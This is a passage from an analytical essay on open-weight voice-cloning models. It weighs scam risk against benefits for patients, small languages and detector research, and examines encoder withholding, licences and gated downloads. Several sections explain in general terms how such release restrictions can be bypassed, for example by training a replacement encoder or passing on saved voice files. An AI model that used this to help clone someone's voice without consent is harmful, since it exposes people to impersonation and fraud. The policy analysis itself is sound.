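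Real victims are also distracted. When Gohsen and colleagues had listeners watch for a digit at the same time, accuracy was 66%, hardly different from the 68% without that task. But an experiment with 30 people could easily miss a modest effect, and the task is much less absorbing than fear.

Practice improves people's ability to detect fake speech only a little. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in *Warning* and found that hearing examples of fake speech beforehand slightly improved their results. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make their judgements more accurate.

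Even a perfect voice clone does not guarantee that a scam succeeds. A target who believes the voice may have no savings or may call another relative first. Targets who doubt the voice may still pay. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often complied with scam callers despite voicing suspicion.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024) comes closest to a controlled test of fraud itself. The researchers built an automated caller from publicly available AI technology and tested it on 240 participants. It persuaded many of them to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about phone fraud. This is evidence that a synthetic caller can hold a live conversation and extract information. But the participants gave away information, not money, and the result is weak evidence about cloning, because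 an automated caller can succeed without sounding like anyone the victim knows.

No experiment has yet combined a relative's cloned voice, an emotional plea, a real phone line and a request for money, and one would be hard to run ethically. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups about such calls with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often relied on people they trusted to work out whether something was a scam. A victim can expose the scam by calling the relative back, however good the clone is, but focus groups can't test whether a frightened person would think to do so.

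## What open weights give disabled users, small languages and researchers

Estimates of added harm leave out the fraud that criminals would have committed anyway, and estimates of benefit should likewise leave out what people could get without open weights. If a free hosted service would restore a patient's voice equally well, publishing a model adds little for that patient. It also matters whether a benefit depends on copying a particular person's voice, because a developer can withhold that ability and publish the rest.

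### Voice banking

Voice banking means recording people's speech while they can still talk, so that software can later speak for them in the same voice. Many people who need it have motor neurone disease (MND), which gradually weakens the muscles used in speaking. *Communication Support for People with ALS* cites a database in Nebraska in which about 95% of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of MND, became unable to speak before they died. Others have cancer and lose their natural voice in a single operation, such as a laryngectomy, which removes the voice box.

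Older systems needed a lot of audio. *Making my voice and owning its future* describes how the Scottish company CereProc built a voice in 2010 for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to throat cancer but had left hours of broadcast-quality recordings. Most patients have no such recordings, and it is hard to make enough in the weeks before surgery. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System for a Patient* cites a study of 61 people awaiting laryngectomy. The researchers ruled out 31 because their voices were already too poor or they could not cooperate well enough. Only 18 of the other 30 finished, each reading 210 to 1,400 sentences.

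With zero-shot cloning, patients need to record only about a minute of speech. For *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) recorded 34 people at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru who were about to lose half or more of their tongue. Each patient talked about their life into an iPhone for 30 to 60 seconds, and the team used 10 to 12 seconds of the recording to clone the voice with IndicF5, an open model for Indian languages. Eight recordings were too poor to use. The team cloned the voices of all 26 other patients, who spoke Kannada, Tamil, Hindi or Indian English.

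At the first check-up after surgery, the patients scored their clones from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs, 3.5 for whether they would use or recommend it, and only 2.5 for whether they felt comfortable hearing it. The low comfort score may be due as much to hearing a voice they had just lost as to flaws in the clone. The questionnaire was new and unvalidated, and the patients knew that their own hospital was running the research. Dange and colleagues did not test whether the clones helped anyone communicate. Surgeons removed about half the tongue in 21 of the 26 patients, so some may still have had usable speech.

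A short recording can also restore the voice of someone who did not bank it in time. *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes the experience of Ian Barry, an Australian television director with MND. He read 50 set phrases for his first voice-banking program, which reproduced his slow, blurred speech and deepened his sense of loss. In 2025 ElevenLabs cloned his voice from a short recording made before his illness, and he could again hear himself speak clearly. This is one man's account, but older voice banking could not help people who had waited as long as he had.

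Barry still has to type everything the clone says. In *A Voice Conversion System from Electrolarynx Speech to Preoperative Patient's Speech*, Nishio, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) instead tried software that converts one laryngectomy patient's electrolarynx speech into the patient's voice from before the operation. An electrolarynx is a hand-held device that replaces the vibration of the voice box and gives speech a mechanical buzz.

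Cloning is no use to people who have never spoken reliably, because they have nothing to record. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use speech devices. They kept 53 of 692 responses and discarded the rest as fake or unverifiable. Of those 53 respondents, 57% rated the ease of personalising their voice as poor. Weinberg grew up in Argentina, lost his speech at fifteen and spent more than ten years with voices that sounded nothing like him. He now uses an Argentine voice that he made without cloning or open weights, by giving ElevenLabs a written description.

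### Why tone matters

A flat synthetic voice can make its user sound bored or rude. *17 Ways to Say Yes* (Pullin and Hennig, 2015) quotes Colin Portnuff, who had ALS: "I want to be able to sound sensitive or arrogant, assertive or humble". It also quotes his complaint that remarks had got him into trouble when a different tone might have excused them. He said he would readily give up his device's voice for a more expressive one that was just as clear.

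Emotion is only part of tone. Pullin and Hennig asked 40 people familiar with speech devices to list 17 ways they would want to say "yes", and got more than 250 different descriptions. Fewer than half named an emotional state. Many of the others, such as "patronizingly", were about the relationship between speaker and listener. A device with buttons for happy, sad and angry would not let its user express most of these tones.

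Barry finds that his voice clone doesn't yet fully capture the emotional nuance of living speech, and the Bengaluru clones kept the manner of the original recording. With a model like Voxtral, which takes a speaker's manner from the reference clip, patients would benefit from recording themselves joking and complaining as well as reading calmly.

*CoCoEmo* (2026) describes a more flexible method that changes the activations inside a speech model (the intermediate numbers it computes while generating speech) to add or blend emotions without retraining. Outsiders can use this method only if they have the weights or the developer builds the control into its service. The paper names people with speech impairments among those who could benefit. For example, a patient whose only recording is calm could use the method to sound delighted. The paper also acknowledges that stronger emotional control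 increases the risk of misuse. A criminal could use the same recording to make her sound terrified.

### Voices for neglected languages

Many small languages have no good synthetic voice. Efik, a language of southeastern Nigeria with about 1.5 million native speakers, had no documented text-to-speech system until Edet, Oyo-Ita and colleagues (2026) recorded three hours of one speaker and fine-tuned four open models for *Towards Digital Preservation of Efik*. Five native speakers rated the results from 1 to 5. The best model, MMS-TTS, averaged 3.80 and could generate up to three minutes of speech without lapsing into nonsense. It started from weights already trained on Yoruba, another Nigerian tonal language. Orpheus, a newer and more expressive model, averaged 3.08 and sounded like a European man. VITS averaged 1.08.

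Even the best Efik voice made mistakes with tone, which can change the meaning of a word. But a small university team still produced an intelligible voice from three hours of speech, probably in large part because of the earlier training on Yoruba. MMS-TTS doesn't clone voices, so this benefit would remain even if every developer withheld cloning.

Dialects and accents have similar problems. *Singlish, Can or Not?* (2026) fine-tuned Chatterbox for Singapore English, which most commercial services would treat simply as English. Similarity to a real Singaporean accent rose from 0.51 to 0.64 for speakers in the training data. An automatic quality score fell from 3.34 to 2.75, but that brought it closer to the score for real Singaporean recordings. The scoring software evidently gives other accents higher scores, so a developer who optimised for it would remove the accent from the model's speech.

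Some communities need open software more than open weights. At the University of Waikato in New Zealand, master's student Kingsley Eng made a voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori from less than eight hours of recordings. He and his supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, tried three open-source designs and chose Piper, which runs offline. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Eng and Keegan could have trained such a voice from scratch with only the code and the recordings.

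Control of the recordings was a major reason for the University of Waikato's AI voice project. Te Ao Māori News' *university of waikato ai voice project backs maori led sovereign ai* (2026) reported concerns about the copyright of Māori voices and about how overseas companies handle data. The same concerns can make a community unwilling to publish its own model, because anyone could then use it to fake an elder's speech. Kessler, Ravana and Todd (2025) built a prototype for Haida, a critically endangered language of Alaska and British Columbia, and found that disguising the speaker's voice reduced audio quality or made pronunciation less accurate. A community can also download open weights released by others, adapt them to its language and keep the adapted model private.

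Cloning itself was useful for Asturian and Aragonese, two minority languages of Spain. The public recordings came from many different people, and a simple speech model learns best from one voice. *Cloning Voices for Endangered Languages* (JarbasAl, 2025), by a contributor to the open voice-assistant project OpenVoiceOS, describes how the project gave an existing cloning tool a few seconds of a donor's voice, used it to produce the whole collection in that voice, and trained small models on the result. JarbasAl calls the results imperfect and gives no scores. A preset voice might have been just as consistent, but the project could not have chosen the donor.

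Hosted services are also better at small languages than this history suggests. In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,469 hours of Bible readings in 37 languages, about 94 hours for each, and compared open models with Google's hosted Gemini-TTS. Listeners rated Gemini highest in most of the languages tested. Models trained on a single language were more intelligible, and listeners preferred them in several African languages, but open models trained from scratch got much worse when the text wasn't from the Bible. For some of these languages, the hosted voice is already the better choice for ordinary use.

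Also, results achieved with very little data may not carry over to neglected languages. *Align2Speak* (2025) cut the share of wrong characters in Portuguese from 33.00% to 3.94% with half an hour of Portuguese speech and further automatic training. But Portuguese has a settled spelling and many good tools, while Guzmán and colleagues point out that truly neglected languages often have inconsistent spelling and poorly aligned recordings. Open weights don't remove the work of recording speech and preparing text. GiellaLT's *Preparing text for TTS*, a guide from a project that builds tools for Sámi and other northern languages, recommends about ten hours of speech and warns that preparing the text alone can take months.

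### Detectors and repeatable experiments

Training a detector requires examples of fake speech. For ASVspoof 5, the 2024 round of a public challenge for detectors, volunteers made these from recordings of about 2,000 people. They used 32 attack methods, including Coqui's openly released XTTS. The organisers used different methods for the final test than for the training data, so a detector could not succeed merely by learning the traces left by the programs used for training.

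Open generators made it much easier for volunteers to contribute. The VoiceCraft group's case for releasing weights is strongest when a team wants fake speech that no shared collection includes, such as calls in Kannada over a bad phone line, or when nobody has yet shared enough of a new model's output.

Cloning also lets researchers change who is speaking while keeping the words the same. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that listen to conversations track who said what or guess from the words. In recordings of real conversations, they replaced one remark with the same words in another participant's voice, so that the correct answer changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2% on one type of question about the original recordings, but 47.6% once the altered versions counted too. The team then used VoxCPM2, an open voice-cloning model, to make about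 20,000 clips for training a better model. They made the test clips with a different cloning model, IndexTTS 2, so that the new model couldn't exploit VoxCPM2's quirks.

The same technique can test for bias. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) used the open model Sesame-1B to read patient descriptions in 36 voice profiles that varied in demographics or emotion, then gave the recordings to AI models that make clinical decisions. If the advice changes with the voice while the symptoms stay the same, the voice is a likely cause. Synthesis errors could also affect the advice, so the researchers generated three versions of every sentence and kept the one that a speech recogniser transcribed best, though about 6.4% of words were still wrong.

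A hosted cloner could produce these recordings too, but another team may be unable to repeat the experiment after the provider updates or retires the model. With downloaded weights, researchers can name the exact version and rerun it years later, or examine its internals to find out why it failed.

### Privacy, cost and continuity

Dange and colleagues ran everything on a hospital workstation without a graphics card or an internet connection, and sent no recordings to an outside company. This removes one way a patient's voice could leak, but someone could still steal the recording and the clone from the hospital. The hospital had not yet settled its rules for storing, exporting and deleting them.

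The workstation was also slow, taking about half an hour per voice for two clips that together lasted little more than a minute. That is fine for preparing set phrases but far too slow for conversation. Smaller models can run faster than real time on a laptop, as Kyutai's Pocket TTS does, but a patient who speaks Kannada needs a model that can generate Kannada at that speed.

The savings from open weights are a modest benefit for individual users. At Mistral's price for hosted Voxtral, someone who typed 10,000 characters a day would pay about $58 a year, which is a real expense for many disabled people but small compared with the price of a speech device or a therapist's time. Local models save more for a research group that needs thousands of hours of audio.

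Continuity seems to me the strongest of the three. A hosted voice consists of stored data describing the speaker and a model that uses that data to produce speech. If the company closes, the user usually loses access to both. Phrases already saved as audio files will still play, but the user can't say anything new in that voice. The user can take the original recordings to another service if someone kept them, but the new copy will sound a little different, and a person who can no longer speak can't record more. Depending on the contract and the law, the company may delete the stored recordings or sell them with the business.

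A voice can also change while the company is still in business. When ElevenLabs updated its model, Weinberg's carefully refined Argentine voice began to shift accent mid-sentence. This was more serious for him than it would be for most customers because he used the voice for public speaking.

Open weights protect against both problems. When Coqui shut down in early 2024, people who had downloaded XTTS could keep using it. But someone still has to keep the software working on new devices, which is a lot to ask of a patient or carer. Sámi developers have faced a similar problem. The first North Sámi voices, from 2015, were closed-source, and GiellaLT's *Speech technology resources for Julev Sámi (SMJ)* lists recreating them as open source among its goals.

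### Which benefits depend on local weights or cloning

The table separates benefits that depend on having the model on the user's own machine from those that depend on cloning a chosen voice.

| Benefit | Needs local weights? | Needs cloning? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving patients their own voice back | No | Yes |
| Doing so without recordings leaving the hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a restored voice if the host closes or changes its model | Yes | Yes |
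| An expressive voice or a regional accent for a device user | No | No |
| A first synthetic voice for a small language | Usually, for fine-tuning | No |
| One consistent training voice from many speakers' recordings | Helpful | Yes, though a preset voice might do |
| Training a detector | No, if others share clips | Only to make the clips |
| Repeating a voice-swapping experiment exactly | Yes, unless the host preserves the old version | Yes |
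| Adjusting emotion through a model's activations | Yes, unless the host offers the control | No |

A model can run locally without its weights being public. Apple's Personal Voice runs on the user's phone although Apple has not published the model, and a hospital could buy a private licence to run Voxtral 3 on its own servers. Publishing the weights lets people use a model without asking the developer. The Bengaluru team found that the standard English version of F5-TTS lost their patients' Indian accents, so they wrote the English text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and gave it to IndicF5 instead. A company might well have declined to support a project with 26 patients, or charged more than the hospital could pay.

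### Alternatives to publishing a cloner

Free hosted cloning is the strongest alternative to open weights for patients. It gave Barry a better result than his first voice-banking program, he didn't have to install a model, and the company can check who is asking. But he got it free because of his MND diagnosis. A person with a less familiar condition may not qualify, and the company can change the terms or the model. The service also needs an internet connection whenever the user wants to speak.

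Phones that bank voices locally don't need an internet connection and keep the recordings private. Apple's early version of Personal Voice asked the user to read aloud for 15 minutes, which is much easier than reading 1,400 sentences but still hard for someone whose speech is failing. One person in Weinberg and colleagues' survey struggled to finish the recordings and then found that the voice sounded very American. Banking a voice from read prompts also can't restore one that is already gone, whereas an old recording restored Barry's. The user also remains tied to one manufacturer's devices and choice of languages.

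Under controlled access, a developer could give approved research teams the weights or a frozen version of the model. That would be enough for most detector research and many bias tests, especially if the teams could publish the audio they generate. But the developer would decide who counts as a researcher and could turn away its critics. Others could check a result only if they also got access. A master's student with eight hours of Māori recordings, or a volunteer working on Aragonese, might never get through the application.

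## Releasing a model without the part that copies voices

Several benefits of open weights, such as a first synthetic voice for a language with few speakers or an expressive voice for a speech device, do not depend on copying a particular person's voice. A developer can try to keep these benefits and avoid most of the impersonation risk by publishing the backbone, the decoder and some preset voices but withholding the voice encoder. Anyone can then make the model speak any text, but only in the voices that come with it.

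### Why the model can speak but not copy

The backbone of such a model receives text and numbers computed from a recording, never the sound itself. When someone asks the public version of Voxtral for a sentence in its preset voice "casual_female", the backbone uses numbers that Mistral computed before the release. It predicts further numbers, and the decoder turns those into a waveform. The encoder is needed only to produce the first set of numbers, which Mistral has already done for every preset.

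The download doesn't include the encoder, which turns the waveform of a new reference clip into numbers the backbone can use. The decoder does the reverse, turning numbers into audio. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a request that includes a clip fails with an error about the missing encoder weights.

A rule in the code against reference clips would be much weaker than leaving out the weights needed for cloning, because a user could delete the rule but couldn't recover the missing weights by editing the code. Kyutai gives a similar reason on the model card of its own preset-only model. It restricted cloning instead of adding a watermark because users of an open model can easily turn watermarking off, and because existing watermarks didn't survive compression in its early experiments.

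Developers withhold different components. Mistral withheld the encoder half of its codec, which also hampers fine-tuning because recordings must be encoded before they can be used for training. Kyutai withheld a separate model that condenses ten seconds of speech into a "voice embedding".

### What each developer withheld, and why

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS 3 without its encoder in March 2025, citing "security issues" without elaborating. Researchers could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and the company would check them for safety problems and then publish the encoded versions for everyone.

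Kyutai followed in July with Kyutai TTS 1.6B, which speaks English and French. In May, Kyutai (2025) had promised access to the cloning model "in a controlled way". In the release post, Kyutai (2025) said it was holding back cloning "to prevent abuse", and on the project page it says it wants to ensure that people clone voices only with consent. Kyutai gave users a library of hundreds of voices and invited them to donate their own. The restriction does not seem to have deterred many people, since the model card shows about 151,000 downloads in a month.

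Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B in December 2025, three months after it withdrew the code of the original VibeVoice over misuse. The small English model starts producing speech after about 300 milliseconds. The release includes a language model, a network that generates the sound features and a decoder, but Peng and colleagues removed the encoder so that users could not encode voices themselves. They also added a watermark and a spoken disclaimer to the output.

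Peng and colleagues said they supplied voices only in encoded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to get the first words out faster. Speed is a reason to pre-encode the voices but not to leave out the encoder, because Microsoft could have released both. Anyone who wants another voice has to contact the team, which has not published its criteria for approving requests. Later that month, Peng and colleagues added experimental voices in nine other languages and eleven more in English.

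Mistral gave no reason for leaving out the encoder when it released Voxtral's weights in March 2026. *Voxtral TTS* presents the open weights as support for further research, and the launch announcement says only that the open version comes with "several reference voices". The model card directs people who want a custom voice to Mistral's hosted service, where any customer can clone a voice. The announcement also invites visitors to try the model with a recording of themselves.

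### The people in the voice library

Releasing a model with only preset voices protects people whose voices are not among them, but every user can make a preset voice say anything, which exposes the person who supplied it.

Kyutai's voice library draws on research recordings, audiobook readers, a voice actor and volunteers. It also includes the voice of Charles de Gaulle, taken from a 1940 speech, though he could not be asked for consent. The volunteers came through a donation scheme that ran from June 2025 to February 2026, in which 228 of 374 submissions passed verification. According to Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, each donor reads random sentences aloud, and Kyutai compares that voice with the donated recording. This makes it hard to donate somebody else's voice from an old clip.

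Kyutai plainly warned donors what they were agreeing to. The *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025) allows Kyutai to publish donations under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets people use the recordings for any purpose. An acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful uses, but Kyutai admits in its privacy policy that it has "very limited means" of enforcing this. If a donor withdraws, Kyutai will delete the voice from its own published collections, but it can't guarantee that people who already have copies will stop using them.

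The terms also told donors not to mention their name, address or anything else that could identify them. This is a sensible protection against distress scams, because a criminal with an anonymous recording doesn't know which relatives to call. It protects donors much less against a colleague or former partner who recognises their voice.

### What legitimate users lose

The cost falls most heavily on someone who wants their own voice back and wants to use it offline. None of the three releases meets that need directly:

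- With Kyutai TTS, the only public route was to donate the voice, which meant publishing it for everyone. The verification sentences also ruled out people who could no longer speak, even if they had good recordings from before their illness. The scheme has now ended.
- With VibeVoice-Realtime, a patient has to ask Microsoft for help, and the model card limits the model to research.
- With Voxtral, the patient can clone their voice easily, but only on Mistral's servers, so they can't use it offline.

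Kyutai's *InvincibleVoice* is a communication tool for people who have lost their speech. It listens to a conversation, uses a language model to suggest several replies, and speaks the one the user picks. The recommended set-up sends the audio to the company Gradium. A user with enough computing power can instead run everything at home, which Kyutai says gives complete privacy and ownership. But this more private set-up relies on Kyutai's own speech server, so a user running Kyutai TTS 1.6B has to choose a voice from the library, which makes it harder for patients to sound like themselves.

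Withholding the encoder can also limit expression, because a preset recorded calmly will tend to sound calm. Kyutai's library has two speakers in a range of emotions, so that people can experiment with one person in several moods. The other speakers from the same set of recordings have only one ten-second sample each. Without the encoder, a user who wants a particular voice to sound amused can't record a more amused clip and use that instead.

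Withholding the part that copies voices stops researchers from checking the developer's claims about cloning. Kyutai, Microsoft and Mistral all published similarity scores for cloning, but outsiders can't repeat those tests with the public files. ByteDance planned to partly solve this by publishing encoded versions of the clips in some common benchmarks. That would let others repeat a standard test, but not run a new one on, say, elderly speakers or noisy phone recordings.

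In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user named twpc argued that withholding the encoder limits what people can study and build, and that publishing it would help the community find and fix vulnerabilities. The first point is right. The second is an argument about ordinary software that fits badly here, because an encoder that copies a stranger's voice is working as its developers designed it to, so there is no bug to fix.

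Developers could give patients much of the encoder's benefit without publishing it. An encoded voice works offline with the public model, just as a preset does, so the developer could check a patient's identity, encode the recording and return the file privately. The patient could keep using it even if the developer shut down. ByteDance did nearly this with its review queue, but it published the results. A private version would need staff and another proof of identity for people who can't read a sentence aloud, perhaps a letter from a speech therapist. The recording would also have to leave the hospital once, which some patients and hospitals would not accept.

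### The commercial interest in keeping cloning hosted

A company that sells voice cloning has a financial reason to leave it out of a free download, and Mistral's business model closely fits this pattern. VentureBeat (2026) described open weights as a way to win users, while Mistral earns money from its platform, customisation and managed infrastructure. The article said Mistral was releasing "the full model weights", although the public files lack the encoder. Developers noticed the gap, and Slator reported complaints on Reddit about the lack of full voice customisation.

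On the published evidence, commercial interest explains the missing encoder at least as well as safety does. If Mistral's main aim had been to prevent misuse, we would expect it to check consent carefully on its own service. Its usage policy forbids cloning anyone without explicit consent, but Mistral AI's *Voices*, the documentation for creating a custom voice, lists only two required items, a name for the voice and an audio file, and the documented request has no field for proof of consent. OpenAI requires a consent recording along with the sample. Mistral may run checks that the documentation doesn't mention, and hosting the service at least lets it close accounts.

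Mistral's licence is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the model card, the weights carry a non-commercial licence because the preset voices come from recordings with that licence. Kyutai had the same problem with some of its voices, but it released its model under a licence that allows commercial use and listed separate terms for each set of voices.

Kyutai is a non-profit and gave a safety reason from the start, but people who worked on its model later gained a commercial interest in cloning. Gradium, the company behind the recommended set-up for InvincibleVoice, was the lab's first spin-out, and Science|Business reported that it had raised $70 million in seed funding. Gradium says its founders include Neil Zeghidour, Alexandre Défossez and Laurent Mazaré, and Kyutai credits all three as creators of Kyutai TTS. Slator's *Paris-based AI voice startup Gradium nabs $70M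 seed* lists instant cloning from a ten-second sample among the company's features, with up to 1,000 clones depending on the plan.

This overlap is weak evidence about Kyutai's motive. Gradium launched publicly only after the July 2025 release. Kyutai has also put out free models that compete with Gradium's cloning, which it would be unlikely to do if it were protecting a sister company's product. Gradium's involvement also benefits some patients. Gradium's *Invincible Voice* (2026) announced that the company would power the assistive system, and Kyutai says Gradium will provide the speech for the planned online version for free.

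Safety and commercial motives can also lead to the same decision, and outsiders usually can't tell them apart. How a developer treats people with a good reason to clone voices offline is better evidence than its stated motive. Privately returning a patient's encoded voice would cost a company little in sales, so a refusal would be hard to explain on safety grounds.

### How much misuse it prevents

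A preset-only model would still be useful for some fraud even if nobody replaced the missing encoder, because a caller posing as a bank employee or a tax official doesn't need a particular person's voice. Removing the encoder helps mainly against scams that imitate someone the victim knows, fake celebrity endorsements and attacks on speaker verification.

Releasing a model without the part that copies voices does help against impersonation of a specific person. A criminal could search a large library for a preset that resembles the target's voice, but Barrington and colleagues found that a merely similar voice is much less likely than a clone to pass for the target's.

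The bigger weakness is that a criminal can use another model. Open models that clone a voice from a few seconds of audio run on an ordinary laptop, and installing one takes far less skill than restoring a missing component. Withholding an encoder therefore prevents much misuse only if the full system copies voices better than the open alternatives. The developers' own tests allow a rough comparison, but only between scores in the same row.

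| Withheld cloning system | Test material | Its speaker similarity | Best open rival in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | English news articles | 77.1 | CSM, 82.5 |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | French news articles | 78.7 | Dia, 61.1 |
| VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | Short English samples | 0.633 | MaskGCT, 0.714 |

In English, an open rival would have produced a closer copy in both cases, so withholding the encoder probably prevented very little misuse. In French, however, Kyutai's system was well ahead of Dia, the only open rival Kyutai tested in that language, and also ahead of the better of the two ElevenLabs models, at 63.8. Withholding the encoder therefore denied criminals a real advantage in French, at least for a while.

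Mistral did not compare Voxtral with open models, so the same calculation isn't possible. In *Voxtral TTS*, listeners preferred Voxtral's clones to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5's in 79.8% of comparisons in Hindi and 72.9% in Arabic, well above the figure for English. Withholding the encoder may matter most in languages like these, where criminals have fewer good alternatives. But any customer can clone voices in the same languages through Mistral's hosted service.

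Fine-tuning is another way to give a released model a particular voice. The software has become easy to use, but Gohsen and colleagues still needed at least an hour of speech per person. An example from Kyutai (2025) used 20 hours of recorded dialogue to change the voice and manner of Moshi, its conversational model. Public figures and narrators have that much audio online, but most private individuals probably don't, so the amount of audio needed protects them better than the difficulty of the training does.

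To replace the missing component, someone would need experience training audio models, a collection of speech, and access to graphics chips. That is beyond a casual user but takes much less than building the whole system. Kyutai trained its full model on 32 data-centre chips with 2.5 million hours of audio, and Voxtral's missing encoder is a small fraction of the full model. Outsiders have reported working around a missing encoder. The difficulty also offers less protection than it appears to, because one capable person can do the work and share the result with others.

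Withholding an encoder mainly delays misuse and deters people who would misuse voice cloning if it were easy but won't look for another tool. The developer can still release the encoder later if better open models make the restriction pointless.

Developers can also undo the restriction through their other releases. Microsoft's repository still links to the weights of the original VibeVoice. Kyutai published a smaller English model that can clone voices and reports its speaker similarity as about 74, close to the main model's 77.1. In January 2026, six months after holding back cloning to prevent abuse, Kyutai released Pocket TTS with cloning included.

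## Licences, access gates and withdrawal after release

Kyutai attached conditions to the cloning version of Pocket TTS. Anyone who wants it has to log in to Hugging Face, share their contact details and accept a list of prohibited uses. Like licences and later withdrawals, these conditions don't change what the model can do, so they fail when someone ignores the terms or gets the files elsewhere.

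### What the licences allow

Most open voice models carry one of a few standard licences. MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from software, allow nearly everything, and Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents. The Creative Commons licences CC BY and CC BY-NC, which come from publishing and the arts, require credit, and CC BY-NC also rules out commercial use. Some developers limit their models to research, and some add a list of forbidden uses. For example, *StyleStream 2.0* (2026) announces a plan to publish a model that converts voice styles in real time, under a licence that prohibits impersonation.

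| Licence | Voice model | Commercial use | Republishing the weights | Ban on impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Chatterbox, VibeVoice-TTS | Yes | Yes, with the copyright notice | None |
| Apache 2.0 | ZONOS2 | Yes | Yes, with notices | None |
| CC BY 4.0 | Pocket TTS | Yes, with credit | Yes, with credit | None in the licence itself |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Voxtral | No | Yes, with credit and not for profit | None |
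| Research-only | AudioCALM (planned) | No | Depends on the wording | Yes, in AudioCALM's case |
| Other licences with use restrictions | StyleStream 2.0 (planned) | Depends on the wording | Usually, if the restrictions go with the files | Yes |

A scammer who downloads an MIT-licensed model and keeps the copyright notice has complied with the licence. CC BY-NC excludes the scammer, since fraud is presumably commercial, but someone already breaking the criminal law is unlikely to care. The non-commercial restriction has more effect on honest users. A company can't sell a speech device containing Voxtral's public weights, and a bank that wants to test its speaker verification may need legal advice on whether the test counts as commercial.

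Lists of forbidden uses can also exclude people with beneficial uses. *StyleStream 2.0* relies on some voice classifiers whose licence forbids clinical and commercial use as well as surveillance. If a cloning model had the same terms, a hospital could not use it to restore patients' voices.

Normally, only the party that granted a licence can enforce it. A woman whose voice a stranger has cloned is not a party to the stranger's licence, so she has to rely on other laws. The developer would first have to identify the user, which is difficult when the model runs offline. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, because a computer sets them during training. If it does not, the licence terms bind only people who agreed to them, and not someone who got the file from a friend.

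There seems to be no public case of a developer suing over a voice model's licence. When Microsoft found people misusing VibeVoice, it removed its own files and reported no action against any user.

A model can also inherit terms from its training data and from the model it was built on. Arata and Kurihara trained T5Gemma-TTS partly on Emilia, a collection of online speech licensed for non-commercial academic research, and partly on public-domain audiobooks. They built it on a Google model that has its own terms of use. A company that wants to use T5Gemma-TTS has to check the terms of both the data and the Google model.

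Even if a release complies with every licence, the speakers may not have agreed to anything. Lee and colleagues note that a licence to use recordings is not consent to generate new sentences in a person's voice. They had no such consent from the people in their voice-swapped conversations, so they removed the speakers' names and restricted the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research. They don't consider this full anonymity, because someone may recognise the voice.

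### The gate on Pocket TTS

A gated repository requires users to identify themselves and accept terms before they can download a model. Kyutai published two versions of Pocket TTS in January 2026, a gated one that clones voices from an audio file and an open one limited to ready-made voices.

The terms on Kyutai's gated page forbid cloning without "explicit and lawful consent", fraudulent calls, and presenting generated audio as a genuine recording of a real person. Kyutai also disclaims all liability for uses that break these rules. The gate records who accepted the terms and how to contact them, but it can't record whose voice they copy or what they make it say, because that happens on their own computers.

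A hosted service can keep a more useful record. PatientDesk AI, the company behind *Alania-2*, stores each customer's statement of consent with the cloned voice, which links the customer to that voice even if the statement is unverified.

Kyutai's records would be of little help in tracing a scam call. Early in 2026, its list of models showed about 32,600 downloads of the gated version of Pocket TTS and 35,800 of the open one. Even if police knew that a scammer had used Pocket TTS, they would have a list of thousands of accounts and nothing to connect any of them to the call. The similar totals also suggest that the gate deterred few people, although the counts include repeat and automated downloads.

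The licence weakens the gate further. According to phoonnx, a project that repackages speech models, the weights of Pocket TTS are under CC BY 4.0. Anyone who has passed the gate may therefore republish the files as long as they credit Kyutai, and people can download those copies without accepting the gate's terms. CC BY also forbids republishers from adding restrictions. Ungated copies of the cloning version have appeared. Kyutai could argue that its list of prohibited uses still applies to them, but someone who downloaded such a copy could reasonably reply that they never agreed to the list.

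People can also share a cloned voice without sharing the cloning model. Kyutai's software can save a voice as a file containing the model's internal state after it has processed an audio clip. The open version's ready-made voices come in the same form, so someone with gated access could probably clone a voice and send the file to someone who has only the open version. This could help a patient whose speech therapist got access on their behalf, but it could help a criminal group just as much.

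Kyutai also doesn't seem to check consent in projects it knows about. Its documentation lists outside software that uses Pocket TTS, including a project that lets players talk to characters in the game *Hogwarts Legacy* "with their original voice". Kyutai doesn't say there whether the actors behind those voices agreed.

The developer could set a stricter gate by asking applicants about their purpose, approving them individually and forbidding them to pass on the weights. That would give it a legal basis for having copies removed, which CC BY does not. But a single approved user could still leak the files, and many of the students and volunteers who benefit most from open weights would probably not apply.

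### The withdrawal of VibeVoice-TTS

Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, its model for long podcasts, on 25 August 2025, and published the weights of the larger version, VibeVoice-Large (also called 7B), a day later. On 4 September, Microsoft deleted the Large weights and the code repository, according to a notice that an outside developer attached to a backup of the code. The repository came back the next day without the code.

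On 5 September, Peng and colleagues said they had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". They added that Microsoft had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft (2025) kept that wording into December but later replaced it with a plain statement that it had removed the code. Microsoft could not have met the original condition, because it could not control what people did with copies they already had.

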